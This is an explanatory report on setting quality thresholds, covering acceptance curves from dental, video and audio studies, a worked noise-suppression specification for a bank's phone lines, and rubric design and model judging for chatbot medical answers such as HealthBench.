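If the limit is set where 50% of people accept an output, average acceptance will be higher when most outputs fall well inside it. In the phone example, suppose the strength of the ring varies evenly between 0 and the 50% limit of 2.5. Averaged over those calls, about 86% of listeners would accept what they heard. If an engineer saves computing power by letting every call reach the limit, acceptance falls to 50%, though every call still passes.

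Requiring a larger share of people to accept an output can make the allowable defect far smaller. Schussler and colleagues report that each additional unit of color difference multiplied the odds of a patient accepting the match by 0.36, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.98. Their curve therefore reaches 50% acceptance at a difference of 2.83 but 90% only at about 0.7. Even tabs of the same labeled shade sometimes differed by more than 0.7, so a manufacturer could hardly guarantee a match that close. The curve is also unreliable so far from its midpoint. It predicts that more than a fifth of patients would reject a difference of 1.59, but none of them objected to the pair that differed by that much. A team that wants a 90% limit should test many defects near the expected 90% point instead of extrapolating from the middle.

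Video researchers often set the limit at 75%. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) use the "satisfied user ratio", the share of viewers who see no difference between a compressed video and the original. They note that premium subscribers expect a picture indistinguishable from the original. A 75% limit on this measure lets a quarter of viewers notice the compression, but it is still stricter than a limit of 75% acceptance, since some people who notice will not mind.

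The same percentage can mean something else in another experiment. In a common design, viewers must say which of two videos is better. *Fix Your Netflix Experiment*, by Janowski, Pinson and colleagues, explains that if 75% pick the original, only half the viewers have noticed a difference, because the other half guess and are right half the time. A requirement that uses a "75% threshold" should therefore include the question and the possible answers.

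Average ratings, which many teams already collect, can't replace yes-or-no questions for finding the threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having 20 people rate videos from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible damage). If 75% of viewers notice nothing and give a 5, and the other 25% notice damage but aren't annoyed and give a 4, the average should be 4.75. Videos at the 75% point, the first step down in quality, averaged 4.79, close to the rating predicted from the threshold. Videos a further step down, which 75% of viewers could not tell from the first step, averaged 4.51 at the same resolution. But the uncertainty ranges overlapped so much that a video rated 4.7 could have been at either step.

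Average ratings also depend on the test. Janowski and colleagues note that the meaning of "excellent" changes with the range of quality people see in the session, so the same quality may be rated 3.5 in one laboratory and 3.8 in another. A tolerance limit of 3.5 for the naturalness of a voice is of little use unless the test stays the same.

### Who is asked, and what they expect

Experts usually notice smaller defects than lay people do. Waller, Evci and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptibility and acceptability of color differences of single tooth implants*, compared implants with the matching natural teeth in 20 patients. Dental technicians detected a color difference of 2.7, dentists 3.3 and lay people 4.4. But people who notice smaller defects don't always have stricter limits for accepting them. *Perception and Acceptance of Shade Variances in the Smile*, which summarizes the same experiment,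 reports that the technicians accepted differences up to 4.4, while the dentists' limit was below 3.7.

If the question is whether customers will complain, customers should answer it. Experts are more useful for catching a defect early, or when users cannot see the defect at all. A patient reading the hospital newsletter cannot notice that a summary omits the age limit. A survey of readers would find it perfectly acceptable, because the omission leaves no trace on the page. The hospital could show readers the missing fact and ask whether they would have wanted it, or it could ask doctors how much harm the omission might do. (Expert panels can also set the pass mark for a whole rubric, which is a different task.)

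A yes-or-no question about acceptance misses the people who accept the quality but are annoyed by it. *Study on the Relationship Between Quality and Acceptability Annoyance* (2024) describes a scale for video services with three classes: acceptable, annoying but acceptable, and not acceptable. The scale has two thresholds, one where annoyance begins and one where people stop accepting the quality. These could correspond to the Goal and Tolerable levels of a Planguage specification. In *Estimating Metric Thresholds For Acceptability and Annoyance of User Generated Video Content*, Ak, Gera and colleagues (2024) translate such thresholds into limits on automatic quality scores, which software can check without asking anyone.

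Both thresholds depend on what people expect. *Quality of Experience for Streaming Services* (2019) lists cost and type of subscription among the factors that shape how viewers judge quality. A researcher can account for this by asking some viewers to judge as paying subscribers and others as users of a free service. The free users might accept a blurry film that the subscribers would call annoying or refuse. A company that offers both services would then need two limits for the same defect, or one based on the subscribers.

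In a second paper, *Comparison of crowdsourcing and laboratory settings for subjective assessment of video quality*, Ak, Gera and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of experiment in a laboratory and with people recruited online. The online participants expected slightly higher quality, and instructions meant to change their expectations had less effect on them. A cheap online survey could therefore miss a real difference between paying and non-paying users.

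People also act differently from how they rate. Janowski and colleagues let 40 people choose a film on Netflix and lowered the picture quality one step about every 90 seconds. Viewers who found the quality disturbing had to get up and press a button beside the television, which restored the best picture. For each of the 31 viewers with usable data, the researchers fitted a psychometric curve relating the chance of pressing the button to an automatic quality score from 0 to 100. One viewer had a threshold of 84 and a steep curve, with about a 92% chance of pressing at a score of 80 and 3% at 90. Another had a threshold of 69 but a curve so flat that the chance of pressing was still 11% at 95.

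The viewers' thresholds were spread widely and almost evenly, so a single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. When people disagree this consistently, letting them adjust a setting can help more than moving the limit. A caller who hates the metallic ring could choose weaker noise suppression and put up with more barking.

Months later, the same people rated short clips in a conventional test. Four viewers had never let the film's quality fall below 80, but they rated 14 to 24% of the clips with quality below 80 as good or excellent. Differences in how generously people rated the clips explained only about 14% of the variation in their button-pressing thresholds. The two measures matched much more closely after the researchers divided the viewers into a demanding group and a relaxed group, but they did this by hand after seeing the data, so the result needs to be tested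 on new viewers.

Services with many users can observe their behavior instead of asking them what they accept. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) compares how often people stop watching under different conditions. Pauses in playback influenced leaving roughly a hundred times as much as picture quality did. People were also less tolerant of pauses when the picture was full high definition, so improving one quality may make people less tolerant of flaws in another. Such data show what people do, but someone may leave because the video is boring, not because its quality is poor. The data also come too late for a team deciding whether to release a product.

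### How accurate is accurate enough?

The same approach works for a program's error rate. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) starts from a system that was 85 to 90% accurate at identifying which household appliance was using electricity. Later researchers raised this to 94%, which took several years and new hardware. Nobody knew whether users would have been content with the earlier version.

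Their survey describes an application and then a series of imaginary track records. In one, you used your clothes dryer ten times in three months. The system reported it correctly eight times and named another appliance twice. It also reported the dryer twice when you were using something else. Recall and precision are therefore both 80%. Each application had 16 records, combining four levels of recall with four of precision, from 50 to 100%. The survey gave counts because people reason better with counts than with percentages. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to find the accuracy acceptable, to find the system useful and to start using it.

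Kay and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, with a weighted average of precision (P) and recall (R) in place of the size of a defect. The average that fitted best was

P^α × R^(1−α),

where α is the weight on precision. At 0.5 both count equally, and below 0.5 recall counts more. Fifty people took part. For the electricity monitor and for an app that locates colleagues at work, α was 0.49. For a burglar alarm that sends the owner a text message it was 0.42 among people who also judged a version that calls the police, and for the police version it was 0.53. The detector was the same in both, but a false alarm costs much more when the police come.

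This can change which system is better. Suppose one version of the alarm has 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has 60% precision and 90% recall. Both have an F1 score, a standard measure that weights precision and recall equally, of 0.72. With the weight for text messages, the version that catches more burglars scores 0.76 and the other 0.71. With the weight for police calls, it scores 0.73 and the other 0.74. That last difference is too small to rely on, since the uncertainty range for the estimate of 0.53 included an equal weighting. It is clearer that people wanted fewer false alarms when each one had worse consequences.

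The curve also shows how much an improvement would raise acceptance. Each gain of 0.01 in the weighted average typically raised the odds of acceptance by about 20%, so a gain of 0.05 would raise acceptance from 50% to about 71%. The same gain would add much less if 95% of people were already satisfied, and a team could work on something else.

People's ratings of imaginary track records only weakly predict how they rate systems they have used. In a second survey, 22 people rated the rain forecasts they already used, whose real accuracy the researchers knew, and then rated imaginary versions. Predictions based on the imaginary ratings missed the real ones by 0.93 points on average, only slightly better than the 1.09 points from always guessing the middle rating. People were more accepting of real forecasts than of imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy affected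 their ratings of real forecasts less. This may be partly because people stop using forecasts they find unacceptable. A limit taken directly from a survey about an imaginary system could therefore be stricter than users need, so the team should check it against users' reactions once they have used the real system.

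## Noise suppression: a worked specification

A limit on the metallic ring covers only one defect in a phone call. Background noise, such as the caller's dog barking, is another, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

Suppose the bank wants noise suppression on its phone lines so that clerks can hear callers over dogs and televisions. A manager drafts the requirement "as little background noise as possible". A system that muted every call would meet it. Real suppressors can fail in a milder way, because removing more noise usually damages the voice.

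### Why removing noise damages the voice

Reinten, de Ronde-Brons and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction*, describe a suppressor of the kind found in hearing aids. It works on about 20 milliseconds of sound at a time:

1. Split the sound into frequency bands, from low to high.
2. In each band, estimate how strong the speech is compared with the noise.
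3. Turn down the bands in which noise dominates.
4. Put the bands back together.

In the simplest version, the software multiplies each band by r / (1 + r), where r is the estimated ratio of speech to noise. If r is 4, the band keeps 0.8 of its strength, and if r is 1, it keeps 0.5. The software has to estimate r because it receives the speech and noise mixed together. If it estimates 1 when the true ratio is 4, it turns that part of the voice down much too far. Rapid changes in the bands can also add audible artifacts.

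Designers can limit the damage by capping how far the software may turn a band down. This cap is the *strength* of the suppression, measured in decibels (dB). A strength of 6 dB lets the software halve the sound pressure in a band, while 18 dB lets it cut the pressure to about an eighth.

### Rating the voice and the noise separately

If listeners give a single rating to a call with less noise but a worse voice, each of them has to decide how much the two should count, which makes the ratings less reliable. The International Telecommunication Union's test procedure for noise suppression, ITU-T P.835, therefore asks for three ratings:

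| Scale | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Very distorted | Not distorted |
| Background noise | Very intrusive | Not noticeable |
| Overall quality | Bad | Excellent |

The average rating on each scale is a *mean opinion score*.

P.835 began as a laboratory test. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) adapted it for paid online participants. Participants first pass a hearing test and a check of their earphones and surroundings. They listen to the clip again before each rating and always rate overall quality last.

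Naderi and Cutler compared this version with laboratory testing on 12 reference conditions with known amounts of noise and distortion. The online and laboratory scores had correlations of 0.925 for voice, 0.984 for background and 0.974 overall, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the correlation could be 1 even if every online score were a point too low. The typical gap between the two sets of scores was 0.73 points for voice, 0.51 for background and 0.33 overall, so a voice that scores 3.5 in the laboratory might score 2.8 or 4.2 online.

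Results from repeated runs of the online test agreed much better with each other. Across five runs on separate days, with different people each time, the correlations were about 0.99. The bank should therefore name the version of the test in its requirement and include the same reference recordings every time.

Developers who need an answer within minutes often use DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts the three ratings from the processed recording alone. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021), in *DNSMOS P.835*, trained it on about 30,000 clips that people had rated, then tested it on 17 other suppressors. When they averaged the scores for each suppressor, the correlation with human ratings was 0.94 for voice and 0.98 for both background and overall quality. For single clips it was only 0.71 for voice, 0.83 for background and 0.82 for overall quality. Two groups of five people who rate the same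 clips agree about equally well, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8, so neither DNSMOS nor a panel of five can safely be used to fail a single call.

### The 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge

Microsoft has run a series of public competitions for noise suppressors. Reddy, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *INTERSPEECH 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge*, report the first one judged with P.835. The main track had 19 teams, whose software had to work during a live call with a delay of at most 40 milliseconds. These are some of the results:

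| Recordings | Voice | Background | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3.89 | 2.61 | 2.77 |
| Winner | 3.90 | 4.66 | 3.78 |
| Entry A | 3.92 | 2.59 | 2.78 |
| Entry B | 3.79 | 3.76 | 3.37 |
| Entry C | 3.11 | 4.18 | 2.96 |
| Entry D | 2.86 | 3.60 | 2.64 |

All but two teams made the voice worse than in the untreated recordings. One of them, entry A, removed almost no noise. The other, the winner, removed most of the noise without measurably changing the voice, as its gain of 0.01 is well within the margin of error.

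Under the manager's draft requirement, C would beat B because it leaves less noise, but listeners preferred B by 0.4 points. D reduced the noise by one point on the background scale, but listeners liked the result less than the untreated recordings.

Naderi and Cutler fitted a formula to the results and their reference conditions:

overall = 0.644 × voice + 0.452 × background − 0.844

In the formula, a one-point gain in voice quality raises the overall score about as much as a 1.4-point gain in background quality. If the voice stays at its untreated score of 3.89, the overall score cannot exceed 3.92, even with a perfect background score of 5. The winner was already within 0.14 points of that limit, so any large improvement had to come from repairing the voice itself, for example by removing echo.

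### How much suppression people choose

The formula describes an average listener, but people differ in how they weigh noise against distortion. Hearing-aid researchers have measured these differences directly.

In a 2014 experiment, Brons and colleagues compared the strength of noise suppression at which each participant could first detect distortion with the strength that participant preferred. As Reinten and colleagues summarize the results, everyone preferred suppression stronger than their own detection threshold, accepting audible distortion in return for less noise. A participant's threshold did not predict their preferred strength. A requirement that nobody should hear any distortion would therefore have given all of them less suppression than they wanted. In earlier research on the same algorithm, people with hearing loss had an average threshold of 6.7 dB and an average preferred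 strength of 11.9 dB.

Reinten and colleagues then separated the two effects. Their 12 participants had mild to moderate hearing loss. Some recordings had less noise but no distortion, some had distortion but little noise, and others had both, as real suppression does. Each participant made 198 comparisons, each time choosing the recording they would rather listen to all day. All of them liked having less noise to a similar degree, but they differed much more in how much the distortion bothered them. Seven liked real suppression best at its maximum strength of 24 dB, while the rest weighed noise and distortion more evenly. The participants who tolerated distortion had all used hearing aids for more than five years, so people may get used to it, but 12 people are too few to establish that.

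Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, tested ten people with normal hearing, ten with mild hearing loss and ten with moderate loss. Each person made 180 comparisons among ten strengths from 0 to 18 dB, listening to speech against a babble of voices. The median preferred strength rose with hearing loss, from 8.2 dB for normal hearing to 11.6 dB for mild loss and 15.7 dB for moderate loss.

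The participants also fell into three groups by preference. Six wanted no suppression, and the others preferred either a medium strength, averaging 10.8 dB, or the maximum of 18 dB. Each group included at least one person with moderate hearing loss, so a hearing test could not reliably show which setting someone wanted. About 15 comparisons would place most people in the right group in five to ten minutes, though several in the middle group were hard to place.

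The listener's surroundings also affect how distorted speech is judged. Biberger and Ewert (2025), in *Audio Quality Perception of Hearing-Impaired Listeners in Complex Acoustic Environments*, tested 24 older people, half with very mild hearing loss and half with moderate loss. They distorted speech in several ways, such as imitating an overdriven loudspeaker, and sometimes played another voice and pop music at the same time. These competing sounds made distortion harder to detect, but while listeners with very mild loss tended to rate distorted speech higher when the sounds were present, those with moderate loss tended to rate it lower.

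In this experiment, unlike that of Brons and colleagues, detection thresholds partly predicted people's ratings. One likely reason is that participants rated how much a sound differed from a clean original, and the distortion brought no benefit. Noise suppression adds distortion but reduces noise, and a person's detection threshold does not show whether they think that trade is worthwhile.

### Newer systems can change the words

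Many newer systems are *generative*, meaning they produce new speech that fits the recording instead of only turning parts of it down. They can fill gaps and repair a damaged voice, but they can also add sounds the caller never made.

*Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition covering seven kinds of damage, including noise, echo and lost pieces of sound. The main track had 22 entries. Listeners gave the untreated English recordings an average of 2.13 for overall quality. The official winner, which the organizers chose by combining 14 measures, scored 3.24. A purely generative system that finished 13th got the highest listener score, 3.69.

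That system sometimes changed what people said. Saijo and colleagues ran speech recognition on the recordings before and after processing. The share of characters transcribed correctly fell from 69% to 20% for Chinese and from 75% to 37% for Japanese, which the system had not encountered in training. Some of the noisy Japanese recordings resembled English or another European language after processing. For English, the share fell only from 70% to 68%. The listeners had little chance of catching a changed word because they heard only English, without the original recordings for comparison, and were asked about overall quality.

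The latest edition of the competition ended in November 2025. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 entries in the main track. Most of the leading ones combined a generative model with a conventional one that preserves the original signal. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues, 2026) reports that DNSMOS predicted overall scores of 2.95 to 3.06 for the six finalists on the public test recordings.

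These figures cannot be compared with the 3.78 from 2021, because they come from different tests on recordings with more kinds of damage. The best systems now repair much more than noise, but a pleasant voice has become weaker evidence that the words are right.

Asking listeners a better question can help. In a test described in *AuraSE* (2026), 15 experienced listeners compared each processed clip with the noisy original and were told to count a change of meaning or speaker as a fault. However, the listeners combined everything into one score from 1 to 5, so a quieter background could still make up for a wrong word.

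### What the automatic predictor can miss

DNSMOS gave the generative system that garbled Chinese and Japanese the highest score in the 2025 competition, because it rates how speech sounds without comparing it with what the caller said. The same problem appears with two versions of the AuraSE system, one guided by a transcript from speech recognition and one not. Their predicted overall quality was almost identical, at 3.20 and 3.19. But the version with the transcript lowered the share of words that speech recognition got wrong from 9.9% in the untreated recordings to 8.8%, while the other raised it to 12.5%.

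Other predictors share this weakness. In tests reported in *PASE* (2025), a commercial product scored highest on one of them, UTMOS, but speech recognition got 21% of the words in its output wrong.

DNSMOS can also rank systems incorrectly. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors with listeners on every pair of systems in two collections of rated recordings. For each pair, it checked whether the predictor and the listeners agreed on which system was better, or that the two were about equal. DNSMOS agreed with the listeners on 31% of pairs in a collection of real conversations, where choosing among the three verdicts at random would match about a third. In a larger collection with 23 systems, it agreed on 53%. The best of the six predictors reached 77%.

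These results are much worse than the correlation of 0.98 would suggest, probably because DNSMOS was trained on recordings from the Deep Noise Suppression Challenge and is less reliable on other kinds of damage (*Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching*, 2025). Kusunoki and colleagues found that retraining on a few hundred rated clips helped some predictors. On the real conversations, the best retrained predictor agreed with listeners on 86% of pairs even when the systems and speakers were new to it, but another retrained predictor agreed on only 40%.

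Better predictors may come from *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026), in which teams competed to predict listeners' ratings of the six URGENT finalists. For now, a predicted score may rise even when the recordings sound no better to listeners. When Ochiai and colleagues altered one finalist's recordings, the average DNSMOS score rose by 0.49, but 11 listeners heard no improvement.

The bank can still use DNSMOS every week to spot a sudden drop in average quality, but it needs ratings from human listeners to decide whether to install a system.

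### Writing the requirement

The bank's specification might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and the bank should check them by asking its clerks what they would accept.

1. **Conditions.** The test has 100 recordings for each of six kinds of call: steady noise, barking, music, an upset caller, a caller speaking Spanish, and a quiet room. The noise ranges from barely audible to as loud as the voice. Clerks rate the recordings with ordinary office noise around them.
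2. **Floors.** In every condition, the average is at least 3.5 for voice and 4.0 for background.
3. **Target.** In every condition, the average overall score is at least 3.5.
4. **Share of recordings.** In every condition, at least 95 of the 100 recordings score 3.0 or more for both voice and background.
5. **Words.** Clerks write down names and account numbers at least as accurately as they do from the untreated recordings.
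6. **Control.** Each clerk can choose no suppression, medium or strong. Medium is the default, and items 2 to 4 apply to it.

The floors are the lowest tolerable scores, and the target is the score to aim for. Voice and background need separate floors because a good score on one can offset a bad score on the other. Naderi and Cutler's formula gives the same overall score, 3.35, for a voice score of 3.0 with a perfectly silent background and for a voice score of 3.5 with a background score of 4.3. A limit on overall quality alone would treat these as equal, although the clerk has to understand the voice.

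The manager can also use the formula to check whether the numbers are consistent. A system exactly at both floors would score about 3.2 overall, which is below the target. If the voice score stayed at 3.5, the background score would have to reach 4.6 to meet the target. An overall target of 4.0 would rule out any system that only removes noise, because even with a silent background it would require a voice score of 4.0, which is higher than the untreated voices scored in the 2021 recordings.

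### What an average can hide

The 2021 results show why the floors should apply to each condition separately. One team's average voice score was 3.50, exactly the bank's floor, but it scored 3.74 for languages such as Spanish and German, 3.35 for emotional speech and 3.24 for speech with music in the background. It fell below the floor in four of the six conditions. Seven of the 19 teams had average scores that would have met both of the bank's floors, but only four would have met them in every condition. One of the other three missed a floor in only one condition, by 0.02 points, which is too small a gap to be sure that it really fell short.

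An average can also hide bad calls within one condition. Suppose system A scores 4.0 for voice on 90 recordings and 1.5 on the other ten, while system B scores 3.6 on all 100. A has the higher average, 3.75, but the voice is severely distorted in one recording in ten. Under the rule about the share of recordings, A fails and B passes.

This rule needs more ratings than an average does. Suppose individual ratings of a recording have a standard deviation of 0.8. With five ratings, a recording whose true score is 3.5 has about an 8% chance of scoring below 3.0, so a system whose recordings all had a true score of 3.5 would probably fail the 95% rule by chance. With 30 ratings per recording, the chance of such a recording scoring below 3.0 is about 0.03%.

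### Words and the user control

None of the three ratings measures whether the words stay correct. If the software turns "fifty" into "fifteen", the voice may still sound natural, and the clerk has no reason to doubt it. The test callers should read names and numbers from a script, so the bank can check what the clerks write down against it. This requirement applies to every setting of the control.

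The floors cannot apply to every setting, because the barking stays when suppression is off, and a clerk who chooses the strong setting has accepted some damage to the voice in return for less noise. The clerk should control the setting, because callers cannot hear what the software has done to their own voices.

The bank could also choose each clerk's starting setting with a short comparison test like the one Houben and colleagues propose for hearing aids. It should not copy their strengths of 0, 10.8 and 18 dB, since another suppressor may do more or less damage at the same strength. They recommend the middle setting for anyone whose answers show no clear preference.

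## Writing rubric criteria and choosing how finely to grade

The bank could test its noise suppressor with three standard rating scales and a script of names and numbers, but most written answers have no such test. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. A good reply could be long or short and make its points in any order, so the judge needs a rubric.

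### From criteria to a score

A doctor might write this rubric for the parent's question:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care today | +10 |
| Names a sign that calls for an ambulance, such as trouble breathing | +5 |
| Explains why fever is more serious at this age | +3 |
| Suggests giving aspirin, which is unsafe for children | −8 |

The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

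score = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and zᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The positive weights in the example add up to 18. A reply that recommends care today and explains the risk, but also suggests aspirin, scores (10 + 3 − 8)/18, or 0.28. Without the aspirin suggestion, it would score 0.72. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights makes the best possible score 1, however many criteria there are.

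A reply "meets" a negative criterion when it does the harmful thing, so the wording matters. If the doctor wrote "does not suggest aspirin" with a weight of −8, every safe reply would lose eight points. A weight of +8 would fix the sign, but a blank reply would then score 8/26, or 0.31.

A reply that only suggests aspirin scores −0.44, and evaluators handle such negative scores in different ways. HealthBench, a large medical test, averages the scores of all replies and then raises a negative average to 0, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). *Autorubric* raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. If half of a chatbot's replies score 0.8 and half score −0.4, the first method gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.4, because the second counts a harmful reply as no worse than a useless one.

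Even with the first method, a single total can't show whether a system is unhelpful or harmful. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, marks each of 809 criteria as beneficial or harmful and tests ten models in simulated conversations. The models showed the beneficial behavior in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 15.9 points on the first measure and 38.6 on the second. The points a system earns are therefore worth reporting separately from the points it loses.

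### HealthBench and the physicians who disagree

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 different criteria, written with the help of 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A language model generated most of the conversations, as *Medmarks* explains, but physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and a model judges whether the response meets it. Several physicians checked the 34 shared criteria, which cover critical behavior such as sending someone to emergency care.

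OpenAI tested the model judge by comparing its verdicts on the shared criteria with those of physicians. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of an F1 score for "met" and another for "not met", which gives the rarer verdict equal weight. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". Simple accuracy would therefore be misleading, because a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, though its macro F1 would be only 0.44. The actual judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

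Borgohain and Mariathas then analyzed 60,896 verdicts to find out why the physicians disagreed. The physicians, usually two for each case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strictly they graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would have changed little. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular conversation and reply, or on chance.

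Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because a reply that half the physicians pass is one they disagree about, but a weaker pattern remained after Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for that. Missing information or unclear phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. The doctor in the example could therefore prevent some disputes by stating in the test question whether the baby was born early or is feeding normally. This would reduce disagreement only modestly overall, since these gaps explained about 3% of its variation.

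If experts disagree this much, a fair standard for a model judge is to do about as well as one of them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) applies this standard. Three senior physicians graded a model's answers to 159 questions. The researchers compared each physician's grades with those of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The model judge was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition makes a poor judge easier to accept when the test is small, because the interval widens as the researchers test fewer answers.

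In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, one of several successors to HealthBench, with 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. At launch, a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100, the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The scoring adjusts for length because long replies can influence model judges, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes.

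In August, researchers released *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a clinician-reviewed subset of HealthBench for mental health. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) described a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues wrote 2,500 Chinese cases with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria each. In a pilot, shorter lists left out important content and longer ones spread the grade over minor details. They gave all 30 criteria the same weight, which they acknowledge ignores how serious each error is.

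### Yes or no, described levels, or 0 to 10

A yes-or-no verdict suits something that is either present or absent, such as the advice to get care today. It works less well for the explanation of why fever is serious, because a barely adequate explanation and an excellent one get the same mark. A few described levels preserve some of the difference:

- 0: gives no reason
- 1: says that fever is more dangerous in young babies, without saying why
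- 2: explains that an infection can make a young baby seriously ill very quickly

A scale from 0 to 10 could record still smaller differences. But hardly anyone writes a description for each of the eleven scores, so each judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7.

Judges usually agree less often when grades are finer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions. It matched the expert label for 76% of answers when there were two labels, correct and incorrect, but for only 57% when there were five.

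Some of that fall is inevitable, because five labels give a judge more ways to be wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.51 to 0.34, so chance does not explain the whole decline. The model most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", and it frequently gave irrelevant answers partial credit. But the five labels were categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant" rather than steps of quality, so the result may not fully apply to a 1-to-5 scale.

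Deng and colleagues also let the model leave an answer to a human when ten repeated gradings did not agree closely enough. With two labels, a stricter agreement rule raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%, and the model still graded 85.6% of the answers. With five labels, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the model graded only 54%. A team that chooses fine grades may therefore need people to grade many more answers.

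When a model judge grades on an ordered scale, many of its disagreements with the reference verdict are small. In *Autorubric*'s test on 100 chatbot conversations, the judge matched the reference 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four qualities with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38 to 58% of the time but was within one level 85 to 93% of the time. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness, so the test doesn't show that the number of levels caused the difference. An error of one level does little harm in an average over many replies, but it changes the result when the line between pass and fail runs between the judge's level and the correct one.

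The best evidence for a 0 to 10 scale comes from training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had small language models write eight replies to each question. A judge scored the replies with a rubric, and training shifted the models toward the higher-scoring ones. A model learns nothing from a question if all eight replies get the same score, and ties are common with yes-or-no verdicts. For example, if six replies score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied.

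Zhang and colleagues trained two models, each with two different judges, and compared yes-or-no verdicts with 0 to 10 ratings on four medical and scientific tests, for 16 comparisons in total. The ratings reduced ties in every setting and produced the better model after training in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, but in only three of the eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The gains were small, at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

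Switching to ratings raised the weaker judge's accuracy in three of four settings, but it lowered accuracy in all four for the stronger judge, whose ratings helped training most. Both judges' ratings were usually more stable when they graded the same reply again. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three larger models, which may share some of the judges' mistakes, so a comparison with human experts might have given a different result.

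These findings are compatible because training can benefit from rough grades if they help show which of eight replies is better, while a pass-fail decision needs the verdict on each criterion to be right. Yes-or-no criteria are therefore the safer default for pass-fail decisions, with a written description of each level for qualities that come in degrees. A 0 to 10 scale is more useful for ranking drafts or for training.

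### Writing a criterion that two judges read alike

Each criterion should make a single claim. If the doctor wrote "tells the parent to get care today and explains why", one judge might pass a reply that only gives the advice and another might fail it. *Autorubric* applies the same principle to judging by sending each criterion to the model judge separately, because a reply that does well on one criterion may otherwise get undeserved credit on the next.

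A criterion should also describe something a judge can point to. The instructions for writing rubrics in *ClinAlign* (2026) require observable behaviors that are easy to verify from the text. A rubric should therefore say "acknowledges that the parent is worried" rather than "shows appropriate concern." The writer can settle likely disputes in advance, for instance by noting that "call your doctor this afternoon" counts as advice to get care today but "see a doctor soon" does not.

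How often judges agree can depend on the type of criterion. In an experiment reported in *Autorubric*, two models judged long research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those about depth or about listing particular items. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise found that physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with evaluative wording. The wording explained only about 1% of the variation, however, so judges will still disagree about many borderline replies even when a criterion is well written.

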